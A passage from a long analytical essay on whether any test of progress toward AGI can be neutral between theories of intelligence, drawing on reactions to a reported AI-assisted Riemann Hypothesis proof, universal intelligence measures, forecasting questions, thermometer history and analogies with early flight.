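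Some people valued the problem for the understanding a proof would bring. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in March the mathematician Terence Tao said part of the problem's value was that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. After the proof was announced, he said "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. He may change his mind as others explain the proof, since Rubinstein's account already links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions in a surprising way. If the proof does contain new mathematics, it is better evidence that the system can originate ideas than a proof that only combines known techniques at enormous length.

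### Alpöge's share of the work

Alpöge describes a collaboration in which he contributed more at the beginning and Claude contributed more later. He had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. He decided to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and found the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that astonished him, and "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits that he has little mastery of one of the main areas of mathematics involved and that he published before he understood everything in the proof.

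Alpöge's timeline runs about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, it starts with a mathematical result that OpenAI had just announced, so a rival company's work was one of the starting points. *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, says that Alpöge has not disclosed his prompts or how much computing he used. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore say precisely who did what.

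Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, accepted the result and called it "truly, genuinely amazing". He denied that it meant AGI had arrived, because if it had, Claude would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. He also thought current AI could not have found the proof alone. This view has some support, because Claude failed when Anthropic asked it to tackle the hypothesis earlier, though it found a new result along the way. But the two attempts are not closely comparable, because the later one also benefited from OpenAI's result.

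Marcus's argument works better against superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, than against AGI. Human mathematicians also work with people who point them to promising problems, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. By his own account, Alpöge needed Claude as well. Marcus also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long and "hardly elegant". The next day, Alpöge said that his own remark about the page count had been a joke, and two days later Sernau's version cut the code by more than 99 per cent.

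A good way to measure the human share would be to give the same model and budget to several mathematicians who had not prepared for the problem, and to run other copies of the model without guidance. If only the guided copies succeeded, and only with the best mathematicians, Marcus would have a strong case.

### Does skill at mathematics carry over?

Most of the argument since November has been about whether a system that can help prove the Riemann Hypothesis can also do difficult work in other fields. Mathematics in Lean is an especially clear example of work that a program can check, and laboratories can train models more easily on such work than on work where success is poorly defined.

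Invented numbers can illustrate why people disagree so much about what the same proof shows. Suppose someone begins with three hypotheses about the best AI systems: they are weak at hard problems in general, strong only where answers can be checked, or strong almost everywhere. This person gives a weak system a 0.1 per cent chance of producing the proof in 2026 and a generally strong one a 10 per cent chance. The last two columns differ only in the chance given to a system that is strong only where answers can be checked.

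| Hypothesis about AI systems | Before the proof | After, if that chance is 10% | After, if that chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at hard problems | 60% | 1% | 4% |
| Strong only where answers can be checked | 30% | 74% | 22% |
| Strong almost everywhere | 10% | 25% | 74% |

In both cases the proof almost rules out the first hypothesis. That fits the surprise of forecasters on the website Metaculus, whose estimate for a proof was 2035 just before the announcement, though many had probably not updated their numbers for some time. But if checkable skill alone would have been enough for the proof, the odds between the second and third hypotheses remain three to one. The proof is evidence for general strength over checkable skill only for someone who already thinks that the proof requires general strength.

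Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, comes close to saying that it does. He called the proof "the absolute pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment" and argued that the hardest problems in nearly every other major field are easier. He says in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* that a lack of knowledge and context, not of "raw intelligence", had held models back in other areas. According to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, he thinks the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

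Wang's argument assumes that problems in all fields lie on one scale of difficulty, so that a mind that can solve the hardest can solve the rest once it has the relevant facts. Deep Blue is a reason to doubt this, because it could beat the world chess champion and do nothing else. Claude is far more versatile than Deep Blue, which makes the assumption more plausible now, but the proof is little further evidence of that versatility. Wang also concedes a lot by listing the remaining obstacles. Know-how and experiments are much of the work in biology or economics, and a system that lacks them could be a long way from outperforming people.

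Elon Musk went further than Wang. Replying to a post about the hypothesis on 22 November, he wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed readers to the "singularity", the imagined point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up technological development. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. If he meant only that a machine had surpassed people at one very hard task, he assumed nothing about other fields, but by that standard chess programs had been superintelligent for decades. If he meant superintelligence in the usual sense, he needed a stronger form of Wang's assumption.

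Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, answered Musk with examples of what machines cannot do. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reprints his post. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of training data still have no level-5 car, one that can drive itself in all conditions. He added that robots cannot come close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. LeCun, like Chollet, assumes that learning quickly from little experience is evidence of intelligence, and that such learning matters in the physical world as much as anywhere.

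One reader objected that the teenager had already had 17 years of training, and Chollet's formula would count much of what a teenager knows about roads, objects and other people before the first lesson. Another pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Neither objection explains why cars still fall short of level 5 after far more driving data than a teenager gets. A different weakness in LeCun's evidence is that Claude does not drive the cars, so he is combining the failures of several systems, much as an enthusiast might combine the successes of several OpenAI models. His examples are good evidence that the field has not mastered physical skills, but weaker evidence about what the model behind the proof could learn.

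Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, requires less of AI than either Musk or Wang does. He thinks the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. He compared the proof to a company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Such uranium is not weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce some that is. The second hypothesis in the table would be enough to worry him, because his warning does not require Claude to be good at driving or anything else that is hard to check.

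Yudkowsky also stressed that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, which does make the proof stronger evidence. Suppose there are twenty famous problems and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of suiting a machine's particular strengths. The chance that at least one suits them is 64 per cent, so someone who waits to see which problem is solved should not be very impressed. The chance for a single problem chosen beforehand is only 5 per cent. But naming a sign in advance does not establish what it is a sign of, as the early hopes for chess showed. Also, not every early mention of the hypothesis was a prediction. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as Understanding AI describes it, an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware in order to attack the problem. That story illustrates the danger of giving a powerful machine a goal and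 is not a prediction that a machine able to prove the hypothesis would be dangerous.

Yudkowsky's premise is therefore that AI research is enough like mathematics for the same methods to work. Parts of it are, since a machine can check whether a change made a program faster, and a model can try thousands of changes. Other parts are harder to check than a proof in Lean. A laboratory may have to train a large model for weeks to find out whether an idea was good, and no program can check whether a research question was worth asking. Even if LeCun is right that machines learn physical skills badly, Yudkowsky could still be right to worry if the parts of AI research that machines can check turn out to be the ones that limit its speed.

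## Whether a test can be neutral between theories

People have disagreed about the same robot trial and the same proof because they held different theories of intelligence. That suggests that no test of progress toward AGI can be neutral between theories. The argument has three premises:

1. A result is evidence of progress only if it is likelier with progress than without it.
2. How likely a pass is without progress depends on what passing requires.
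3. Before anyone has built an AGI, only a theory of intelligence can tell us what passing requires.

If all three are true, a result is evidence only for someone who already accepts a theory, and a designer and a sceptic with different theories have no evidence they can both appeal to.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since it only requires a likelihood ratio above 1.

The second premise is true, but people can often estimate how likely something is without knowing what it requires. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing how each fire will start. Evaluators can likewise count how often systems that clearly lack an ability pass a test of it. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of a benchmark's airline booking tasks. Evaluators don't need a theory of intelligence to discount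 such passes.

Counting is harder when people disagree about which systems lack the ability. Deep Blue was plainly narrow, but people still dispute whether the language models that solved the Winograd schemas in 2019 were progress toward common sense. Past counts can also be unreliable, because the weak results in the 2016 Winograd competition did not predict how well a new kind of program would do three years later.

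The third premise is too strong. Deep Blue showed that winning at chess does not require general intelligence, and people with very different theories could accept this. One narrow system that passes a test is enough to discredit it, but no number of failures by narrow systems can prove that the test requires general intelligence, because the next one might pass. Observation can therefore rule a test out with little help from theory, but someone who wants to endorse a test before AGI exists needs a theory of what passing requires.

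So the argument works against a test that assumes no theory, but it leaves open whether people with rival theories can find a test they all accept.

### A measure that includes every task

If any particular set of tasks favours some theory, one could try including every task. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In the paper's first example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar when it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but a good learner will notice if they are biased and change its guess.

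Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

intelligence = sum over all environments μ of [2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)]

where

- the environments are all those whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- V(μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ;
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves the weight of the environment.

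The list of environments is infinite, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent prefers simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits those numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

Some of the rankings are plausible. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. An agent that just keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, as with Chollet's formula, so Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, investigated whether an approximation could serve as a practical test.

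That work came up on the AGI mailing list in June 2011, in an exchange that Goertzel copied below his essay on partial progress. Russell Wallace suggested a compound test made of many different tasks. Tim Tyler agreed and proposed that a machine should generate the tasks, as Legg had reported doing. Goertzel answered that different AGIs will score highest depending on how the tasks are weighted, and that there are various ways to weight them. Tyler thought that testing intelligence was "pretty-much on the 'solved problems' pile", but Goertzel flatly disagreed.

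Goertzel was right about the weights, which can change greatly with the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. K depends on this machine, much as the length of an ordinary program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter argued that the choice hardly matters. One machine can run another's programs using a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any K, and they expected translators between reasonable machines to be short. But K is an exponent in the formula, so even ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

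Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and agent B does the reverse. If the first environment takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 6, A scores 0.9 ÷ 8 + 0.1 ÷ 64, or about 0.11, and B scores about 0.03. On a machine where the first takes 6 bits and the second takes 3, A scores about 0.03 and B about 0.11.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this problem can be arbitrarily bad. Hutter had helped to invent the measure, yet they call its scores "entirely subjective". The paper examines AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run and that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. Suppose an environment gives zero reward forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. One can choose a reference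 machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. On another reference machine, an agent that does nothing gets close to the highest possible score.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the ones behind their main examples unnatural. A good definition of a natural machine would therefore rescue the measure, but Leike and Hutter found none. One could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose that standard.

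Leike and Hutter proved that no agent, however capable, can beat a different one under every choice of weights if the test includes all computable environments. Whenever two agents behave differently, somebody can describe an environment that rewards either one's behaviour and punishes the other's. With a shorter list of environments, one agent can win whatever the weights, as a model does if it beats another on every benchmark, but someone has to choose the list.

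The formula is also not neutral between theories. A lookup table that stores AIXI's responses for enough early steps can score almost as well as AIXI, but Chollet uses such a table as an example of skill with almost no intelligence. The formula sets no limit on computing power, though Wang considers such a limit essential to intelligence.

### Tests that predict other performance

People might also come to trust a test because its scores keep predicting how well systems do on other tasks, even if they disagree about why it works. Employers, for example, can use a test that predicts job performance whether or not they think it measures a single mental ability.

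Every such prediction goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, asks when that step is justified, a question he calls projectibility. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that the same observations always fit more than one generalisation. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", which means green if first examined before a certain future date and blue if first examined later. Both descriptions fit every emerald examined so far, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

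A system's success at law, mathematics, coding and spatial puzzles fits the hypothesis that it is generally capable, but also the hypothesis that it is good at short, self-contained questions in familiar formats. More questions of the same kind will not distinguish between them, even if they cover more subjects. Evaluators have to change the features named in the narrower hypothesis, for example by making the tasks longer or requiring the system to find its own materials.

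A practical claim usually needs several such steps, and Reynolds shows that good evidence for each step can still leave the claim unsupported. In one example, a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when the examiner supplies the materials. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Together, these results don't show that the reviewed memos are sound. If the tool misses an important case on a fifth of requests, and the reviewers check only the citations in front of them, a fifth of the final memos are defective. Both studies are still correct, because neither measured how often a search misses relevant cases.

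Sellers of legal research tools made a similar leap when they advertised their products as free of hallucinations because the products retrieved text from trusted databases. Reynolds cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues (2025) in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17 per cent of queries.

A chain can also fail when both studies cover the same systems and the same drafts. The numbers below are invented, but they follow another of Reynolds's examples. Each system writes 100 drafts, and lawyers review all of them.

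| System | Defective drafts | Caught in review | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benchmark score | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Low benchmark score | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Both together | 60 | 54 (90%) | 6 |

The benchmark correctly predicts which system writes better drafts, and review catches 90 per cent of defects overall. After review, however, more defects remain in the high-scoring system's drafts, because reviewers miss its subtle omissions but notice the citations that the low-scoring system invents. Someone who relied only on the benchmark result and the overall catch rate would wrongly expect the high-scoring system to leave one defect and the low-scoring system to leave five. To avoid this mistake, evaluators need to record which errors each system made, not just the totals.

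Even a test whose scores fit a theory can predict behavior poorly. Reynolds describes a study by Jung and colleagues (2026) that gave human psychological questionnaires to language models. The scores correlated as psychologists would expect; for example, models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism. But the models' ranking by score did not match their ranking by behavior in corresponding practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

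A series of predictions can be sound if researchers test each step. They could check across many systems whether a benchmark predicts success at a certain kind of work, and then whether success at that work predicts results in other workplaces and in later years. They need to compare different systems because a single system has only one benchmark score, so even a thousand of its tasks cannot show whether higher scores go with better work. A designer and a sceptic could both accept this evidence.

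A record of how well a test's scores have predicted other abilities would support claims only about the kinds of work and the kinds of system it covers. It could not show that a high score means a system is closer to AGI, because there is no AGI whose earlier scores are available to check. That claim would still depend on a theory of intelligence, though less so if the test had already predicted a wide range of other abilities.

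### How thermometers improved without a neutral start

Early thermometer makers had a similar problem, and the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how they solved it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced degrees is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. Checking that requires knowing the true temperature at each point, which requires an accurate thermometer.

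The choice of liquid affects a thermometer's readings. If makers mark a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the space between into 100 equal degrees, the alcohol reads about 44 when the mercury reads 50. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid was right by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating what the mixture's temperature should be. Mercury came closest to his calculations. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which nobody could check without a thermometer they already trusted.

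On Chang's account, investigators escaped from this circle gradually:

1. They began with sensation. People usually agree about which of two things is hotter when the difference is large, and the first instruments only had to match those judgments.
2. The instruments then corrected the sensations. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but an instrument gives the same reading for both.
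3. Investigators looked for fixed points. Boiling water turned out to be less steady than they had assumed, since its temperature varied with the vessel, and they found that the steam above it was steadier.
4. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault set a test that needed hardly any theory of heat. Thermometers of the same type should agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air.
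5. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of heat engines. He and James Joule used that theory to work out small corrections to the gas thermometers that had helped physicists get that far.

None of these steps began from a neutral position. Each used the best instruments and ideas available at the time, including some that later steps corrected.

AGI researchers have something like the first step. Nearly everyone would say that an ordinary adult has more general intelligence than Deep Blue, and that a chatbot that can write, program and translate is more general than a machine that only folds towels. A test that reversed those judgments would be hard to defend under almost any theory.

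Regnault's test is the most worth copying. If two teams independently write games to the same specification, the two sets should rank AI systems in the same order and show similar gains. Ning's private games showed a much smaller improvement for Opus 5 than ARC-AGI-3 did. This resembles the disagreement between mercury thermometers made with different glass, although Ning did not build his games as a copy of ARC-AGI-3. A single test can also fail this check if changing its format changes the scores, as when replacing the digits in the ARC puzzles with symbols lowered GPT-5.2's scores. In such cases, a sceptic and the test's designer can both see that something is wrong even if they disagree about what intelligence is.

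Testers can also check a new instrument against an old one where their ranges overlap. METR, for instance, could compare its new suite of longer tasks with the old suite on models whose time horizons both can measure. If the suites gave different horizons for those models, nobody should trust the new suite to measure longer ones.

The later steps are harder to copy, partly because developers train their systems on tasks that resemble the tests, a problem thermometer makers did not face. Intelligence also may not be a single quantity. Temperature readings converged as the instruments improved, but if AI models are specialising, as Krakauer thinks, better tests may measure several abilities more precisely without ever producing a consistent overall ranking of the models.

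A theory would play Thomson's role if it predicted something its rivals did not and then explained why the existing tests were slightly wrong. Fourati's view that memory is a bottleneck could do this on a small scale if its predictions proved correct and gave researchers a reason to reweight the older tests.

### Ten tasks agreed in advance

People with different theories can also agree on a test before anyone knows the result. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected faster progress than Marcus did, made a bet about ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2027:

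1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and the characters' motives, and summarise it without inventing anything.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
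7. Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The book, the screenplay and the discovery must involve little or no human help. According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage specified that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

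Machines seem closest on the proofs, given Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes argument, though the task covers "arbitrary" proofs, which is much broader. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are weaker evidence about the fourth task, because most video games are more complex than the ones in that benchmark. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested would have failed the fifth task, but they are too old to show what current models can do.

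Three of the ten tasks require a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, so a system must succeed at one or more of them to complete eight. The result may therefore depend on a matter of taste. For example, the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is arguably important enough for the ninth task, but Alpöge contributed more than "little or no" human help. Someone would also have to decide whether a proof from which Tao learned almost nothing is the right kind of discovery.

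The agreement makes it harder for Marcus or Brundage to revise the test after seeing the result, but it doesn't commit anyone else. The list has no physical task, so LeCun, who emphasizes learning to drive, could accept that a machine had done all ten tasks and still deny that it was generally intelligent. The test is neutral for Marcus and Brundage because they both accepted it, even though the choice of tasks reflects ideas about intelligence that LeCun does not share.

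### Forecasting questions and surveys

Forecasters also have to settle in advance what will count as AGI. Anthony (2020) posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* on the forecasting website Metaculus in January of that year. A second Metaculus question is about the "first general AI system", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its rules for a prediction market. Both Metaculus questions require one unified system that can do four things. The table gives the requirements and the median forecasts. The July figures come from Metaculus's list of questions on 26 July 2026.

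| | "Weakly general" | "First general" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turing test at the level of the Loebner silver prize | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | 90% on average across exam questions in 57 subjects, and at least 75% in each |
| Mathematics or coding | Top quarter of students on the SAT mathematics section | 90% on interview-level programming problems |
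| Acting in a world | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |
| Median in October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Median in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Each set of rules contains a theory of intelligence. Both treat AGI as a combination of a few abilities in one system, so great strength in one ability cannot make up for failure in another. The "first general" question requires physical skill, which *A Definition of AGI* deliberately excludes. The "weakly general" question relies on Winograd schemas, which two of their designers came to consider inadequate.

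In July the median forecasts for the two questions were about four years apart, so a newspaper that reported either one as the forecast date for AGI would have been choosing between theories. The wording of the weaker question has also changed. An older copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lacks the phrase "weakly general", so readers at different times could have understood the same question differently.

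Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date for the weaker question moved about ten months later, although AI models improved a great deal in that time. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about the abilities. But they also have to predict whether anyone will run the right tests, and the Loebner Prize contest no longer takes place. Fixed rules prevent arguments about what counts, but they also make the forecast depend partly on details that have little to do with intelligence.

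Rules also cannot guarantee that they describe the event people care about. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76 per cent chance that a system could satisfy the "first general" rules without being AGI. The market was tiny. Its creator decides the outcome by whether he or she would feel comfortable calling the system AGI, so traders were partly forecasting one person's theory of intelligence.

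Even experts' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others, chosen at random, when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of machines reaching that point for every task by 2047 and for every occupation by 2116.

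The 69-year gap is strange, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. Some respondents may think a job involves more than its tasks, such as deciding what needs doing or taking responsibility for the result. Others may have pictured short, well-defined exercises when they read "task" and all the work of a surgeon or novelist when they read "occupation". Someone who thinks of tasks as short exercises will probably also see METR's time horizons, which are based on self-contained tasks, as stronger evidence of progress.

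Agreeing in advance is more useful to rivals if they test the specific point on which they disagree. The two readers of the coffee test disagree only about how often a robot without general learning ability would pass. They could agree which methods count as special-purpose, then pay twenty teams to build coffee robots using those methods. Theory A's pass rate of 5 per cent implies about one pass, and theory B's rate of 60 per cent implies about twelve. The two readers could agree that four or fewer passes would favour theory A, nine or more would favour theory B, and anything in between would suggest that both estimates were wrong. Reynolds recommends settling such rules, including what will count as unresolved, before anyone sees the results.

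Both readers would bring a theory to this trial, but neither would have to accept the other's to trust the count. The result would apply only to the methods the teams knew how to use, so a new method could reopen the question, as happened with the Winograd schemas.

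## How far the comparison with flight holds

Goertzel used the Wright brothers to defend tests that only their designers trusted. Others have used flight to argue about what a test of intelligence should require or how far away AGI is. These arguments depend on different facts about flight, some of which are better established than others.

### Seagulls, beaks and aeroplane seats

*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) describes an imaginary Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight. Moving through the air isn't enough, because a thrown pebble does that. Staying up isn't enough, because clouds and kites do that too. Having wings and feathers isn't enough, because penguins have both. The philosophers give up on a definition and devise a test. One radar screen tracks a real seagull, another tracks an inventor's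 machine, and the machine passes if the philosophers can never tell which is which.

A machine that passed the test would certainly be flying, but helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would all fail. The philosophers admit that failing "proves nothing". A jet and a snowball are both almost certain to fail, so the likelihood ratio of a failure is close to 1. French thought the Turing test had the same fault, since a very intelligent machine would fail it if it didn't answer like a person.

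French also thought that only something that had lived as people do could pass the Turing test. An interrogator could ask how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, and compare the answers with those of people polled beforehand. People hear "ugly" and "cuddly" in "Flugly" without trying, but no dictionary lists the word. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) replied that a computer without a body could answer such questions using statistics from a very large collection of text. The success of language models makes his reply more convincing now than it was then. But it only shows that more machines might pass than French expected, and failing the test is still very little evidence that a machine lacks intelligence.

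French's other complaint was that the Turing test does not measure degrees of intelligence, although a dog is more intelligent than a sparrow and less intelligent than a child. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), agreed that imitation games cannot measure partial progress. In Turing's original version a man pretends to be a woman, and they thought a man who seemed unfeminine in 10 per cent of what he said would almost always lose. If one slip gives a player away and slips are independent, a player who slips in 10 per cent of remarks has about a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 remarks. Reducing slips from 40 per cent to 20 per cent raises that chance from almost zero to about 1 per cent, so most of a player's improvement would happen before the results showed any of it.

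Hayes and Ford compared hiding a machine's inhuman talents to "gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane". They conceded that copying birds was sensible when nobody knew how birds flew, since the beak might have been essential for stability. But they argued that flight advanced quickly only after engineers stopped imitating birds and worked on functions such as lift and control by whatever means they could find. The resulting aircraft can fly at three times the speed of sound, although they cannot land on a branch as birds do.

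This history is slightly oversimplified. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (2018), points out that birds influenced the Wrights in several ways and that the study of flying animals still informs aircraft design. In his first letter to Chanute, in May 1900, Wilbur wrote that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers went on to control their gliders by twisting the wings. Lilienthal, whose tables they started from, had called his book *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. Imitating birds was a good source of ideas but a bad measure of progress, because a glider with a more birdlike tail was not necessarily closer to carrying a person under control. This distinction is enough to support Hayes and Ford's argument about testing.

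Copying a finished example also requires knowing which of its features matter. Brooks made this point with a parable in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). A time machine takes flight researchers from the 1890s into the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747 for a few hours. They return convinced that flight is possible and begin to copy what they saw, which was mostly reclining seats and double-glazed windows. They make the seat frames from solid steel, reasoning that weight can't be a problem if something as heavy as a 747 can fly.

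Brooks was criticising researchers who began with the parts of human thought that people notice in themselves, such as reasoning and planning. He thought they should begin with simple creatures that sense and move. The time travellers could have devised a reliable test of seats, seen scores improve every year, and learned nothing about flying. We can see the time travellers' mistake because we know some aerodynamics, but the parable doesn't identify which parts of intelligence are the seats and which are the wings. A researcher who starts from logic could tell the same story about Brooks's walking robots.

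### Climbing a tree, and flying round the Eiffel Tower

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, compared hopes for intelligent computers to the belief that "someone climbing a tree is making progress toward reaching the moon" (*Mind over Machine*, quoted in the mailing-list post *Hubert Lederer Dreyfus and Herbert Paul Grice*). The climber does get higher, but can't go on past the top of the tree. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already named this mistake the first-step fallacy, in which people take an early success as a sign that the last step will succeed too.

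Someone climbing a tree to reach the moon does get closer with each branch, and an accurate altimeter would show the gain in height, but the climb can go no further than the top of the tree.

In October 1901 Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, steered an airship round the Eiffel Tower and back to his starting point in about half an hour. The Wrights' longest glide that summer was 389 feet, according to Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*. Anyone who measured progress by how far a person could travel through the air under control would have put the airship far ahead. The airship was a real achievement, and airships kept improving for decades, but making a gasbag bigger does not turn it into an aeroplane, which needs wings that lift more than their own weight. The Wrights' gliders were the first step towards a powered aeroplane, which flew two years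 later.

Dreyfus was right that a method's scores can rise even if it has a limit short of AGI, but his image of climbing a tree to reach the moon doesn't show that any particular method has such a limit. The image is persuasive because we know how far away the moon is and roughly how tall trees grow, but nobody knows the corresponding facts about AGI. To show that a method had a limit, Dreyfus needed his separate argument that ordinary people draw on a vast stock of common knowledge, much of it learned through their bodies and their dealings with others. That argument was strongest against programs that followed rules written by hand. Language models learn a great deal of common knowledge from text without anybody encoding it as rules, so a sceptic who wants to use the image against them has to explain where their limit is and why they have it.

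### Fifty years away, or a hundred things missing

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses the history of flight to make an argument about timing. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, but the first powered flight came only two years later. Yudkowsky also cites Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and who oversaw one three years later.

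The anecdote about Wilbur has several versions. In Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, he admits saying "fifty years" and says he has distrusted himself ever since. Mississippi State University quotes a passage where he recalls predicting that people would fly, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Orville remembered the prediction as "Not within a thousand years". The first two versions roughly agree, since Wilbur was 34 at the time, and either is enough for Yudkowsky's purpose.

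Yudkowsky argues that "I don't see how to do this" feels the same to an expert whether the answer is two years away or fifty. If experts say "fifty years" about equally often in both cases, hearing them say it should hardly change anyone's mind. He doesn't claim that pessimism is a sign of imminent success, and he notes that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. His two examples show that experts can be pessimistic shortly before a success, but not how often this happens. Estimating that would require a list of experts' forecasts compiled by someone who didn't know how they turned out.

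Wilbur made his remark on the way home from a bad summer, before the wind tunnel tests. By the end of 1902 the brothers had tested a much better glider and were planning a powered machine, so at least the two of them could see the signs about a year before the flight. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, and that everyone else will learn of it late. It fits less well with his stronger claim that everything looks the same until very near the end, unless a year counts as very near.

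Even the best-informed people did not make reliable predictions once they had succeeded. In a January 1908 letter to Chanute, Wright noted that two years earlier Santos-Dumont and two French enthusiasts had wrongly predicted that someone in France would surpass the brothers within three months. He stood by his own prediction that an independent solution would take at least five years. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909, but by then French builders had watched Wilbur fly, so we can't tell how long they would have needed alone.

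Yudkowsky has another reason for thinking that signs of AGI will stay open to dispute, and it does not depend on flight. People are unsure how much ability each impressive task requires, so the first ones that machines manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Yudkowsky thought that Deep Blue's win over Kasparov taught observers more about chess than about progress toward AGI. This selection effect is a reason to discount early successes, though not to zero, and the discount should shrink as machines manage more of the impressive tasks.

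Brooks used flight to argue for longer timelines. People often remind him that Lord Kelvin and others dismissed heavier-than-air flight less than a decade before it happened, and suggest that AI may also be one change of perspective away from success. Brooks thinks the early sceptics had seen many machines fail despite apparently adequate wings and engines. Those machines lacked control, which the Wrights supplied. Brooks thinks AI lacks "at least a hundred such things".

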